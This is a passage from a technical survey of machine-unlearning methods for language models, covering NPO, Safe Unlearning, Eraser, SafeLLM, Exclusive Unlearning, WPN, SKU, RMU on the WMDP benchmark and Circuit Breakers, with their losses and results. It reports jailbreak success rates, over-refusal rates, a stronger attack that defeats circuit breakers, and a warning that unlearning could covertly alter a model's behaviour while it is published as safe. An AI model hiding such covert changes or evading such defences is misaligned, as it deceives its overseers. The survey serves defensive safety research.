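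A simpler fix for blank replies was to replace the random answers with the sentence "I can't assist it". On OPT-1.3B, 1 per cent of responses were then harmful on the forget set and 3 per cent on new prompts, with diversity above 0.8 on both. Even a developer who has only harmful examples can use this version, because it needs just one fixed sentence in addition. However, this change makes the method partly a form of refusal training.

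### A push that fades

Zhang and colleagues changed the ascent loss itself so that the push weakens as a response becomes improbable. Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats each example in the forget set as the rejected response in DPO, with no preferred response beside it. Dropping the preferred response from the DPO loss and rescaling gives

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

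where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the response's probability as a fraction of what it was in the frozen copy. Since $\sigma(-t) = 1/(1+e^t)$, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 + r^\beta)\right]$$

The gradient of $r^\beta$ is $\beta r^\beta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so the gradient of the loss is

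$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[W\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

Gradient ascent has the same gradient, except that $W$ is always 1. In NPO, $W$ starts at 1, when $r = 1$, and approaches zero as the response becomes improbable.

In the three-token example, the harmful token's probability had fallen from 0.7 to about 0.017 after five steps, which makes $r$ about 0.025. With $\beta = 1$, the weight and the push on the harmful logit are both about 0.05, whereas the push under gradient ascent would be 0.98. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight would still be 0.82. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer, and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

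A small $\beta$ can still work for whole responses, because $r$ is then the product of the probability ratios of all the tokens. If training halves the probability of each of 100 tokens, $r$ is $2^{-100}$. Even with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to about 0.002.

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to its loss, which can't go below zero. The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, because $\log \pi_\theta$ can decrease without limit.

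Zhang and colleagues also proved how fast the parameters drift from their starting values under each method in a simple case, logistic regression with few forget examples that have little in common. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, which is much slower. Because the distance still grows, NPO delays collapse but doesn't rule it out. The proof doesn't cover language models, which have many layers and are much harder to analyse.

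The experiments on TOFU support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and 200 invented authors, and compared each unlearned model with a retrained one by a statistical test. They counted a p-value above 0.05, which indicates no clear difference, as a pass. When the model had to forget 5 per cent of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10 per cent, only NPO with an added loss on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. With more weight on the retain set, this version also passed at 50 and 90 per cent.

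Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved general ability and, unexpectedly, forgetting too, though raising it further to 5 made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss helps the model preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers to questions about forgotten authors. Models trained to say "I don't know" tended to give that reply to common-sense questions too.

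They also found that moving further from the original model isn't always better. On the forget set, the KL divergence exploded under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO, whose output was much more readable. This finding is in tension with Yao and colleagues' aim of moving responses as far as possible from the harmful ones.

A fluent wrong answer to a question about how to hurt someone may still be harmful, although it would be fine for a question about an invented author's birthplace.

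### Keeping a safe reply

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, adapted NPO to harmful requests by adding refusals. Their method, Safe Unlearning, pairs each harmful prompt $x$ in the forget set $D_f$ with a harmful response $y_h$ and a refusal $y_s$. With $D_r$ as the retain set, the loss is

$$L = \alpha L_h + \gamma L_r + L_g$$

with

$$L_h = -\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

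$$L_r = -\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)\right], \qquad L_g = -\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

$L_h$ is the NPO loss up to a constant factor, $L_r$ is refusal training, and $L_g$ is ordinary training on the retain set. The training data consisted of only 100 harmful questions and 1,000 ordinary conversations. An open model without safety training wrote the harmful responses, and GPT-4o wrote the refusals.

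They then removed parts of the loss to see what each did. Without the refusals, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition, such as the word "user" over and over. NPO's fading push therefore hadn't solved the basic problem with gradient ascent, which is that it gives the model no example of a better reply. Without the retain set, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 6.78 to 3.23 out of 10. Its MMLU score fell only from 67.4 to 66.3 per cent, so a multiple-choice test alone would have missed most of the damage. The full method cut attack success rates on new questions to 5 per cent or less under most of the attacks tested.

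Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, started from Llama 2 7B's chat version, which already refused plain harmful questions but could still answer disguised ones. Eraser uses gradient ascent on harmful answers, with random text added before and after each question so that the effect doesn't depend on the exact prompt. To protect general knowledge, it also trains the model to keep its original answers to questions about things named in the harmful text. After gradient ascent alone on bomb-making text, the model gave only a vague warning when asked what potassium nitrate is for, while the original listed nine uses. Eraser preserves the model's original refusals in the same way, with a KL term. The complete loss is

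$$L = \max(0,\, \gamma + L_f) + L_h + L_r$$

where $L_f$ is the average log-probability of the harmful answers, and $L_h$ and $L_r$ here are the KL terms for general answers and refusals. Once the loss on the harmful answers reaches $\gamma$, which Lu and colleagues set to 2, the ascent stops and the model continues training only on what it should keep. Yao and colleagues had recommended continuing the ascent well past the point where the loss becomes high. Eraser can probably stop earlier because its model already had a safe reply to fall back on. Lu and colleagues report that it greatly reduced the success of several attacks without lowering general ability.

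Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, replaced gradient ascent with a direct edit to the model's weights. SafeLLM first scores a response for harm, using a weighted average of an outside classifier's verdict and the model's own judgement of its text. If the score is too high, it looks for the token that contributed most to the harm. It does this by tracing how the model's feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately, raised the probability of each token. It then picks the layer $\ell$ whose removal from the calculation lowers that token's probability most and computes a change $\Delta$ to the layer's weights:

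$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta K_s - E\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta K_c\|^2 \le \theta^2 \|K_c\|^2$$

Here $K_s$ is the layer's input for the harmful token, and $E$ is the difference between the layer's desired and current outputs. $K_c$ contains inputs for which the output should hardly change, and $\theta$ limits that change. A single formula solves this problem approximately, so the edit needs no long training run and can't drift as gradient ascent does. Li and colleagues report large reductions in attack success on Vicuna, LLaMA and GPT-J, with general performance largely intact. They call the forgetting irreversible, meaning that reworded prompts don't bring the harmful response back, which is a weaker property than surviving further training.

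### Forgetting everything outside one field

All of these methods start from examples of harmful behaviour and rely on the effect spreading to harmful behaviour outside those examples. Lu and colleagues noticed that making a model unlearn random text could also make it good at resisting attacks, though its general performance suffered. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (April 2026), Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues deliberately accept that loss, and their method needs no harmful examples. The developer chooses a field such as medicine and trains the model to keep its abilities in that field and lose the rest.

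The text to forget comes from the model itself. Sasaki and colleagues let the model write the start of a user's message, 64 tokens long, and then a reply of 128 tokens. They use a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common and the text more varied. In all they produce 40,000 such samples. The forgetting loss is the average log-probability of this text, and it has a simple meaning. If $p_u$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the length of the text, then

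$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)] = D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_u) - T \log V$$

Since $T \log V$ is constant, lowering this loss makes the model's predictions more nearly uniform. In the three-token example, the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would all move toward one third. Gradient ascent on a fixed harmful response has no stopping point, but this loss reaches its minimum when every token is equally likely. The full loss adds ordinary training on the chosen field:

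$$L = \lambda L_{\text{forget}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{retain}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0.6$ puts a little over half the weight on forgetting, and this worked for three of the four models in the medical experiments.

The method depended heavily on the variety of the generated text. With text generated at a lower temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B still gave harmful answers to 17 per cent of plain questions in one test set, compared with none in the main setting. When the generated user messages were only 16 tokens long, the attack success rate on disguised questions rose from almost zero to between 33 and 40 per cent. The length of the replies made little difference. These results suggest that the samples must cover a wide range of possible prompts. The model's own text also worked better than passages from Wikipedia or from the Pile, a large collection of training text.

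Sasaki and colleagues couldn't get the same result by training a new model on medical data alone. The new model, which started from random parameters, never learned to write basic language and scored close to zero. The method therefore depends on the general language ability that pre-training provides, even though it removes much of the rest of what the model learned.

The medical experiments used about 52,000 medical instructions as the retain set and tested four instruction-trained models. The table shows attack success rates on 2,000 harmful questions, made by disguising each of 100 questions in 20 ways. Plain unlearning is gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples. SKU, an earlier method, subtracts a harmful direction from the model's parameters. All the methods also trained the models on the medical data.

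| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5% | 18.1% | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Medical training only | 48.6% | 60.3% | 39.2% | 45.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 3.5% | 20.8% | 28.6% |
| Plain unlearning | 21.0% | 25.5% | 22.5% | 42.1% |
| Eraser | 17.2% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 45.1% |
| SKU | 11.9% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

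Exclusive Unlearning almost eliminated successful attacks on all four models. No other method came close on all four, although Eraser did on Llama-3.2-3B. The methods differed little on undisguised harmful questions, since plain unlearning reduced the rate of harmful responses to zero on every model. The 2023 results of Yao and colleagues also came from undisguised questions, so they provide little evidence of how well gradient ascent works against disguised ones.

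Sasaki and colleagues adapted Eraser and SKU to their own setting, so the figures for both don't quite describe the published methods. Their version of Eraser keeps the random text around each question but trains on medical data instead of general answers and refusals. Because it lacks the refusal training, one of Eraser's main defences, the 45.1 per cent on OLMo-2-7B is weak evidence against the method that Lu and colleagues designed.

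Models trained with Exclusive Unlearning kept most of their medical ability. On four sets of medical multiple-choice questions, their average accuracy was between 0.3 and 2.2 percentage points below that of models with medical training only. GPT-5 also rated free-form replies to 216 medical instructions, and the two groups' average scores differed by at most 0.06 on a five-point scale. However, DPO sometimes gave better medical results. With DPO, Llama-3.2-3B answered 50.1 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 44.7 per cent with Exclusive Unlearning, and still only 3.5 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded.

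When Sasaki and colleagues retained mathematics instead of medicine, Exclusive Unlearning again reduced attack success to almost zero. But plain unlearning now did nearly as well on two of the models, with attack success rates of 0.6 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B and zero on OLMo-2-1B. The size of Exclusive Unlearning's advantage seems to depend on the retain set.

To see why Exclusive Unlearning resists disguised questions, Sasaki and colleagues mapped how the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B represents different kinds of prompt. Disguising a harmful question moved its representation closer to those of ordinary prompts, on which plain unlearning had left the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. Exclusive Unlearning had also removed the model's ability to answer most ordinary prompts, so the disguise no longer helped. The model could still answer some ordinary prompts that resembled medical ones, such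 as questions about health and biology.

Such maps reduce many dimensions to two, so distances on them are only rough evidence. But if the explanation is right, the method should be weakest against harmful requests that resemble medical questions, such as how to poison someone without a doctor noticing. The harmful test sets were general, so low attack success on them doesn't establish how a medical model would handle such requests.

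The cost outside medicine was severe. The table shows OLMo-2-7B's scores on six general tests before and after Exclusive Unlearning.

| Test | Before | After | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.3% | 47.9% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 46.2% | 30.1% | 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 77.3% | 64.2% | 50% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 59.6% | 35.4% | 25% |
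| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 71.3% | 0.4% | about 0% |
| MMLU | 44.2% | 23.1% | 25% |

The model lost almost all its ability to solve word problems, and its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. It kept some school science and common sense, perhaps because these are closer to medical text. The other three models lost similar abilities, and none solved more than about 1 per cent of the GSM8K problems afterwards. Sasaki and colleagues don't recommend the method for general assistants, but it could suit a hospital that wants a model to answer only medical questions.

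Users of such a system wouldn't normally see the gibberish that the model produces on forgotten subjects, because a separate check replaces it with the sentence "I can't answer the instruction." The check generates 256 tokens, picks a random set $S$ of 32 positions and computes

$$\Delta(x) = \left| \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_u\big) - \log V \right|$$

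The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ is zero when the model is certain of the next token and $\log V$ when all tokens are equally likely. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution is $\log V - H(p)$, so $\Delta(x)$ is the average entropy over the 32 positions. Sasaki and colleagues consider the model to have forgotten how to answer when the score is above 5. An entropy of 5 is like choosing among about 150 equally likely tokens at every step, which is too uncertain to produce a sensible sentence. Changing the threshold to 1 or 3 hardly affected the attack success rate.

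The fixed refusal is therefore part of the software around the model. Anyone with the parameters who skipped the check would see the raw output, which is meaningless but harmless. Further training is a bigger problem. When Sasaki and colleagues trained an unlearned model on only 400 examples of ordinary instructions, its attack success rate rose to about 40 per cent. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommend it only where nobody will train the model again.

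## Methods that work on representations and weights

A language model uses its weights to compute representations of its input, then computes next-token probabilities from the representations in its last layer. Gradient ascent and NPO define their losses on these probabilities. Other methods define a loss on the representations or subtract one set of weights from another.

### WPN

Chen and colleagues' Weighted Positional N-pair learning (WPN) turns the model's reply to each harmful prompt into a single vector, and does the same with one harmless answer and up to five harmful ones. It then trains the model to make the reply's vector more similar to that of the harmless answer and less similar to those of the harmful ones.

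The model's last hidden layer holds one vector $v_i$ for each token. To get a single vector for an answer of $S$ tokens, WPN takes a weighted average in which later tokens count for more:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{S} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + S}$$

For an answer of four tokens, the denominator is 10, so the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Later tokens get more weight because a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the fourth vector can reflect the whole answer. Chen and colleagues also tried using the last vector alone and a plain average, which would give each of the four tokens a weight of 0.25. The weighted average worked best and the last vector worst.

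In an answer of 100 tokens, the second half gets about 75 per cent of the weight and the first ten tokens get about 1 per cent. This weighting is slightly odd for harmful requests, since the opening words often determine whether a reply will help or decline. The later vectors carry some information about the opening, so it still has some effect on the loss through them.

Let $h_y$ be the vector for the model's own reply, $h_+$ the vector for the harmless answer, and $h_-^{(1)}, \dots, h_-^{(K)}$ the vectors for the harmful ones. The N-pair contrastive loss is

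$$L = -\log \frac{e^{F(h_y,\, h_+)/\tau}}{e^{F(h_y,\, h_+)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{F(h_y,\, h_-^{(j)})/\tau}}$$

The loss works only if $F$ is larger for vectors that are more alike, although Chen and colleagues call $F$ a distance function. They used the dot product for OPT and cosine similarity for GPT-Neo, another family of open models. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters.

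Suppose the temperature is 0.1, and the reply has a similarity of 0.6 to the harmless answer and of 0.7 and 0.5 to two harmful ones. The loss is then

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + e^{7} + e^{5}} \approx -\log 0.245 \approx 1.41$$

If training raises the first similarity to 0.8 and lowers the other two to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.07. The gradient pushes hardest against the harmful answer that the reply most resembles. At the start of this example, it pushes about seven times as hard against the closer answer as against the other. Both pushes weaken as the reply moves away, much as in NPO.

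The temperature of 0.1 matters for GPT-Neo because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. At a temperature of 1, the loss with two harmful answers couldn't fall below 0.24, however well the model separated the answers.

The training examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has more than 300,000 labelled question-answer pairs covering 14,016 different harmful questions. Chen and colleagues grouped the answers by question and dropped the questions that had only harmless answers. If a question had only harmful answers, an aligned model supplied a harmless one. They then put the remaining questions to the model they wanted to change, and the judge model labelled its replies. The 500 training examples came from the questions that had drawn a harmful reply. This keeps a small training set focused on questions the model handles badly, but each model may need its own 500 examples.

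WPN has no retain set or KL term, so nothing in its loss preserves ordinary replies. The model keeps its other abilities only because the training is light, with three passes over 500 examples at a learning rate of 0.000002. This still raised OPT-1.3B's harmless rate on the training prompts from zero to 95.8 per cent, while its scores on general benchmarks fell by about three points. Because it has no KL term, WPN also doesn't need to keep a frozen copy of the model in memory. It took less time than gradient ascent with a KL term on the larger models, but more on small ones.

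Unlike gradient ascent, WPN needs a harmless answer for every prompt. A reply that resembles a harmless answer can also be a poor one. When Chen and colleagues asked OPT-1.3B where to get a poisonous snake to release at work, the original model suggested Craigslist or a pet shop. The unlearned model gave better advice, to talk to the employer or a lawyer, but added that no law in the United States prohibits it.

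### Task vectors and SKU

A developer can also weaken a behaviour by first training a copy of the model to show more of it. This idea comes from task vectors, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on some task and its weights before. Adding the vector to the original weights makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. If $\theta^o$ is the original model and $\theta^{\text{bad}}$ a copy fine-tuned on harmful answers, the unlearned model is

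$$\theta^u = \theta^o - \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \theta^{\text{bad}} - \theta^o$$

A weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.53 therefore ends up at 0.47.

For a single training step, subtracting the task vector is the same as gradient ascent, because it reverses a step that would have made the harmful answers more probable. Over many steps, the two methods differ. Gradient ascent's updates stay large as the harmful answers become improbable. The task vector comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where updates shrink as those answers become probable, so it tends to settle at a moderate size. This is probably why subtraction damages the model less.

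It also removes less. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, found that models still gave harmful replies to between 29.5 and 37 per cent of the prompts in the forget set after plain subtraction. Their own method, Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), has two stages. The first trains the harmful copy on a wider range of bad behaviour, and the second subtracts the result as above. The loss in the first stage is

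$$L = \epsilon_1 L_{\text{GD}} + \epsilon_2 L_{\text{RD}} - \epsilon_3 L_{\text{PD}}$$

$L_{\text{GD}}$ is the ordinary training loss on harmful prompts and their harmful answers, and is the only loss a plain task vector uses. $L_{\text{RD}}$ pairs each harmful prompt with random harmful answers to other prompts, so the copy learns to give harmful answers in general, as well as ones that address the prompt. $L_{\text{PD}}$ is the KL divergence between the copy and the original model on normal prompts. Its minus sign means that training increases this divergence.

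Liu and colleagues include this last term because subtraction reverses every change. They reason that if the copy moves away from the original on normal prompts, the unlearned model should end up closer to it. The mathematics doesn't really support this. For a small change $\Delta$, the KL divergence from the original model is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where $H$ is a fixed matrix, and this has the same value for $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$. Driving the copy away should therefore drive the unlearned model about as far away in the other direction.

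In the experiments, though, the term helped. Without it, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B's replies to normal prompts rose from 24.86 to 30.45. The printed formulas contain a second minus sign and, if followed literally, would keep the copy close to the original, which may explain the benefit.

The table gives the main results. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful, and GPT-2 measured the perplexity of replies to normal prompts.

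| Model and training | Harmful rate, forget set | Harmful rate, new prompts | Perplexity, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, original | 54% | 58% | 31.5 |
| OPT-2.7B, gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | over 1,000 |
| OPT-2.7B, plain task vector | 29.5% | 23.5% | 37.6 |
| OPT-2.7B, SKU | 3% | 4% | 25.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 57% | 55% | 19.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 |
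| Llama 2 7B, plain task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, original | 55.5% | 56.5% | 19.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | over 1,000 |
| Llama 2 13B, plain task vector | 37% | 38% | 26.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, SKU | 3% | 4% | 24.3 |

SKU nearly matched gradient ascent on harmful prompts, and its replies to normal prompts stayed fluent. Most of its advantage over a plain task vector came from the random harmful answers. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the harmful rate on the forget set rose from 3 per cent to between 25.5 and 34.5 per cent. A vector built only from matching answers seems to remove those answers and little else.

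Fluent replies can still differ considerably from what the original model would have written. Liu and colleagues measured this with BLEURT, which scores how close two texts are in meaning. The original models scored about 0.85, and the SKU models scored between −1.20 and −1.30. Fine-tuning on harmless answers also lowered the score to about −0.9, so not all of the difference is damage. But they didn't test knowledge or reasoning, and the perplexity figures can't substitute for those tests.

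They also left disguised prompts to later work, which Sasaki and colleagues took up with their adapted version of SKU.

### WMDP and RMU

WPN and SKU both start from harmful replies. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) targets hazardous knowledge instead. It presents the WMDP questions and a method for removing that knowledge.

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 questions on biology, computer security and chemistry at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The biology part has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

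WMDP is a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because publishing a list of dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues instead chose questions about knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. To check the proxy, they tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

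A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because building a weapon takes planning and reasoning as well as facts. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative, since a model that lacks the facts probably can't help much. The test compares only the logits of the letters A to D, so it doesn't measure the harmful correspondence.

The method that came with WMDP is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It disrupts the model's representations of hazardous text at one layer, so that the layers after it can't make use of them. Li and colleagues first draw a random vector $u$ of length 1 and keep it fixed throughout training. If $M(t)$ is the model's representation of token $t$ at the chosen layer, $M_0(t)$ is the original model's, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of a text from the forget set and one from the retain set, the two losses are

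$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_t \|M(t) - c\,u\|^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_t \|M(t) - M_0(t)\|^2\right]$$

and the model trains on $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. The constant $c$ is large, so the forget loss pushes hazardous representations toward one long vector that has nothing to do with their meaning. The retain loss holds representations of ordinary text where they were.

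For example, a two-dimensional representation (3, 4) has length 5. If $u$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $c$ is 20, the target is (16, 12), and the forget loss for this token starts at 13² + 8² = 233. The target points in nearly the same direction as the original vector but is four times as long. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the direction usually changes a lot as well. The increase in length matters because Li and colleagues found that later layers had trouble processing representations that had grown too long.

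RMU updates the weights of only three layers, the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory and makes it practical on larger models. It doesn't need examples of harmful answers. Li and colleagues used scientific papers as the forget set for biology and passages from GitHub for computer security. They didn't apply RMU to chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

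The table gives MT-Bench scores and percentage accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. It includes one baseline, Li and colleagues' own implementation of Yao and colleagues' gradient ascent method.

| Model and training | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
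| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

RMU reduced accuracy on questions testing hazardous knowledge to nearly the level of guessing, and lowered MMLU scores by at most two points. Gradient ascent barely reduced Zephyr-7B's hazardous knowledge and ruined its ability to hold a conversation.

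RMU reduced accuracy in the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous ones, a loss that the overall average obscures. Accuracy fell sharply on virology and computer security, even though those questions are introductory, but held up on college biology and college computer science. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which provided little information during training about where harmless virology ends. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets on biology and computer security to provide that information, but RMU worked less well with them because the model relearned some of the hazardous knowledge.

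They suggest that companies could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted users such as virologists and security professionals. That would limit the disruption to legitimate work if the company can verify who its users are.

Later papers have tried to make RMU more precise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs a representation without regard to its features, even though hazardous and harmless features often overlap, and proposes a selective variant. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat. RMU is therefore no longer the best method on its own benchmark, though it remains a common baseline.

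### Circuit Breakers

Several of the people behind RMU soon applied the same approach to harmful replies. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) observe that a harmful request can be disguised in endless ways, but the model has to produce a harmful reply in every case. If training disrupts the representations behind the reply, the form of the request should matter much less.

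Their main technique, Representation Rerouting, replaces RMU's random target with a simpler requirement. The new representation of a harmful text only has to be at right angles to the old one. Let $r_0(x)$ be the original model's representation of text $x$ and $r(x)$ the new one. For a harmful text $x_s$ and an ordinary text $x_r$, the losses are

$$L_s = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x_s) \cdot r_0(x_s)}{\|r(x_s)\|\,\|r_0(x_s)\|}\right), \qquad L_r = \|r(x_r) - r_0(x_r)\|$$

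The fraction is the cosine similarity. If the original representation is (3, 4), then (4, −3) and (−8, 6) both have a similarity of zero, and either minimises the loss. The maximum with zero stops training from reversing the vector, since the reversed vector would still be closely related to the original.

The balance between the losses changes during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the model trains on

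$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_r$$

At first only the rerouting loss counts, and by the last step the two losses count equally. Training changes only small matrices added to the original weights, which stay frozen.

Zou and colleagues found the cosine loss more stable than the alternatives they tried, including a version of RMU's loss that failed to converge. But they describe that version as using a random vector of length 1, whereas Li and colleagues multiply the vector by a large constant, so the result isn't a fair test of RMU as published.

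In models that already refuse harmful requests, including the request in the training text would set off the refusal, and the training would then act on the wrong representations. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from each example for these models and kept only the harmful reply. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look harmful. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added refusals to this set so that the model would keep declining plain harmful requests in the normal way. Without the added refusals, the model resisted attacks better but lost more of its general ability.

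Zou and colleagues tested two models on direct harmful requests and on nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1. However, over-refusal rose. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 6.2 per cent of ordinary requests, up from 2.2 per cent.

The effect depended on how closely the training text matched the harm being tested. Zou and colleagues split the training text into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Every model resisted requests in its own category well. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. A developer therefore still has to anticipate the kinds of harm, though perhaps not every way of disguising a harmful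 request.

These figures, from June 2024, are probably too favourable. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100 per cent success rate for a stronger version of one of the attacks, which requires full access to the model.

When the circuit breaker takes effect, the reply usually degenerates into incoherent text. The change is easy to detect in the model's representations. In one example, the representations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct diverged in direction from the original model's at the tenth layer, and their norms grew much larger, before the model had generated any tokens. A company could monitor for this change and show the user a proper refusal instead.

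A company that monitors representations may not need to change them. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the original model's representations and stopped the reply whenever the classifier flagged a token as harmful. Across five test conditions, the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 was 80.6 per cent for the original model, 14.3 per cent with the classifier and 11.2 per cent with rerouting. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so it might do worse against someone who did. The classifier also gives no protection once other people have the weights, because they can run the model without it.

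### Side behaviours of misdirection

RMU's random target only has to be useless to the later layers. In *Beyond forgetting* (January 2026), Dang and colleagues asked what happens if the target has a meaning. They started from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode some high-level concepts as directions in the space of representations. If that is right, pushing hazardous representations along the direction for a concept could do more than make the model forget.

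In the experiments, the choice of direction controlled how truthful the unlearned model was, whether its text was positive or negative in sentiment, and how readily it refused. Some directions also improved its in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. These broad effects are surprising because the forgetting loss acts only on texts from the forget set.

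A refusal direction is an obvious target for harmful prompts, and Zou and colleagues suggested trying it in place of orthogonality. It might give the user a polite refusal where a random target gives gibberish. The resulting model would then be hard to distinguish from a refusal-trained one by its outputs alone.

Dang and colleagues also warn that someone could choose a target vector that changes a model's behaviour in some other way, then publish the model as safely unlearned. WMDP and MMLU would probably not reveal this, since neither measures sentiment or how readily a model refuses. Even an honest developer who draws the vector at random can't assume that its direction is meaningless, though a random direction in thousands of dimensions will rarely lie close to any particular concept.

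### What each method needs

All five methods need access to the weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use them. They differ in the text they require and in what the user sees afterwards.

| Method | Harmful answers | Harmless answers to harmful prompts | Retain set | Access to weights | Typical output on a harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPN | Up to five per prompt | One per prompt | No | Yes | A readable reply, often vague advice |
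| Plain task vector | Yes | No | No | Yes, with a fine-tuned copy | Fluent text, still harmful for about a third of prompts |
| SKU | Yes, matching and random | No | Yes | Yes, with a fine-tuned copy | Fluent text, mostly harmless but not necessarily relevant |
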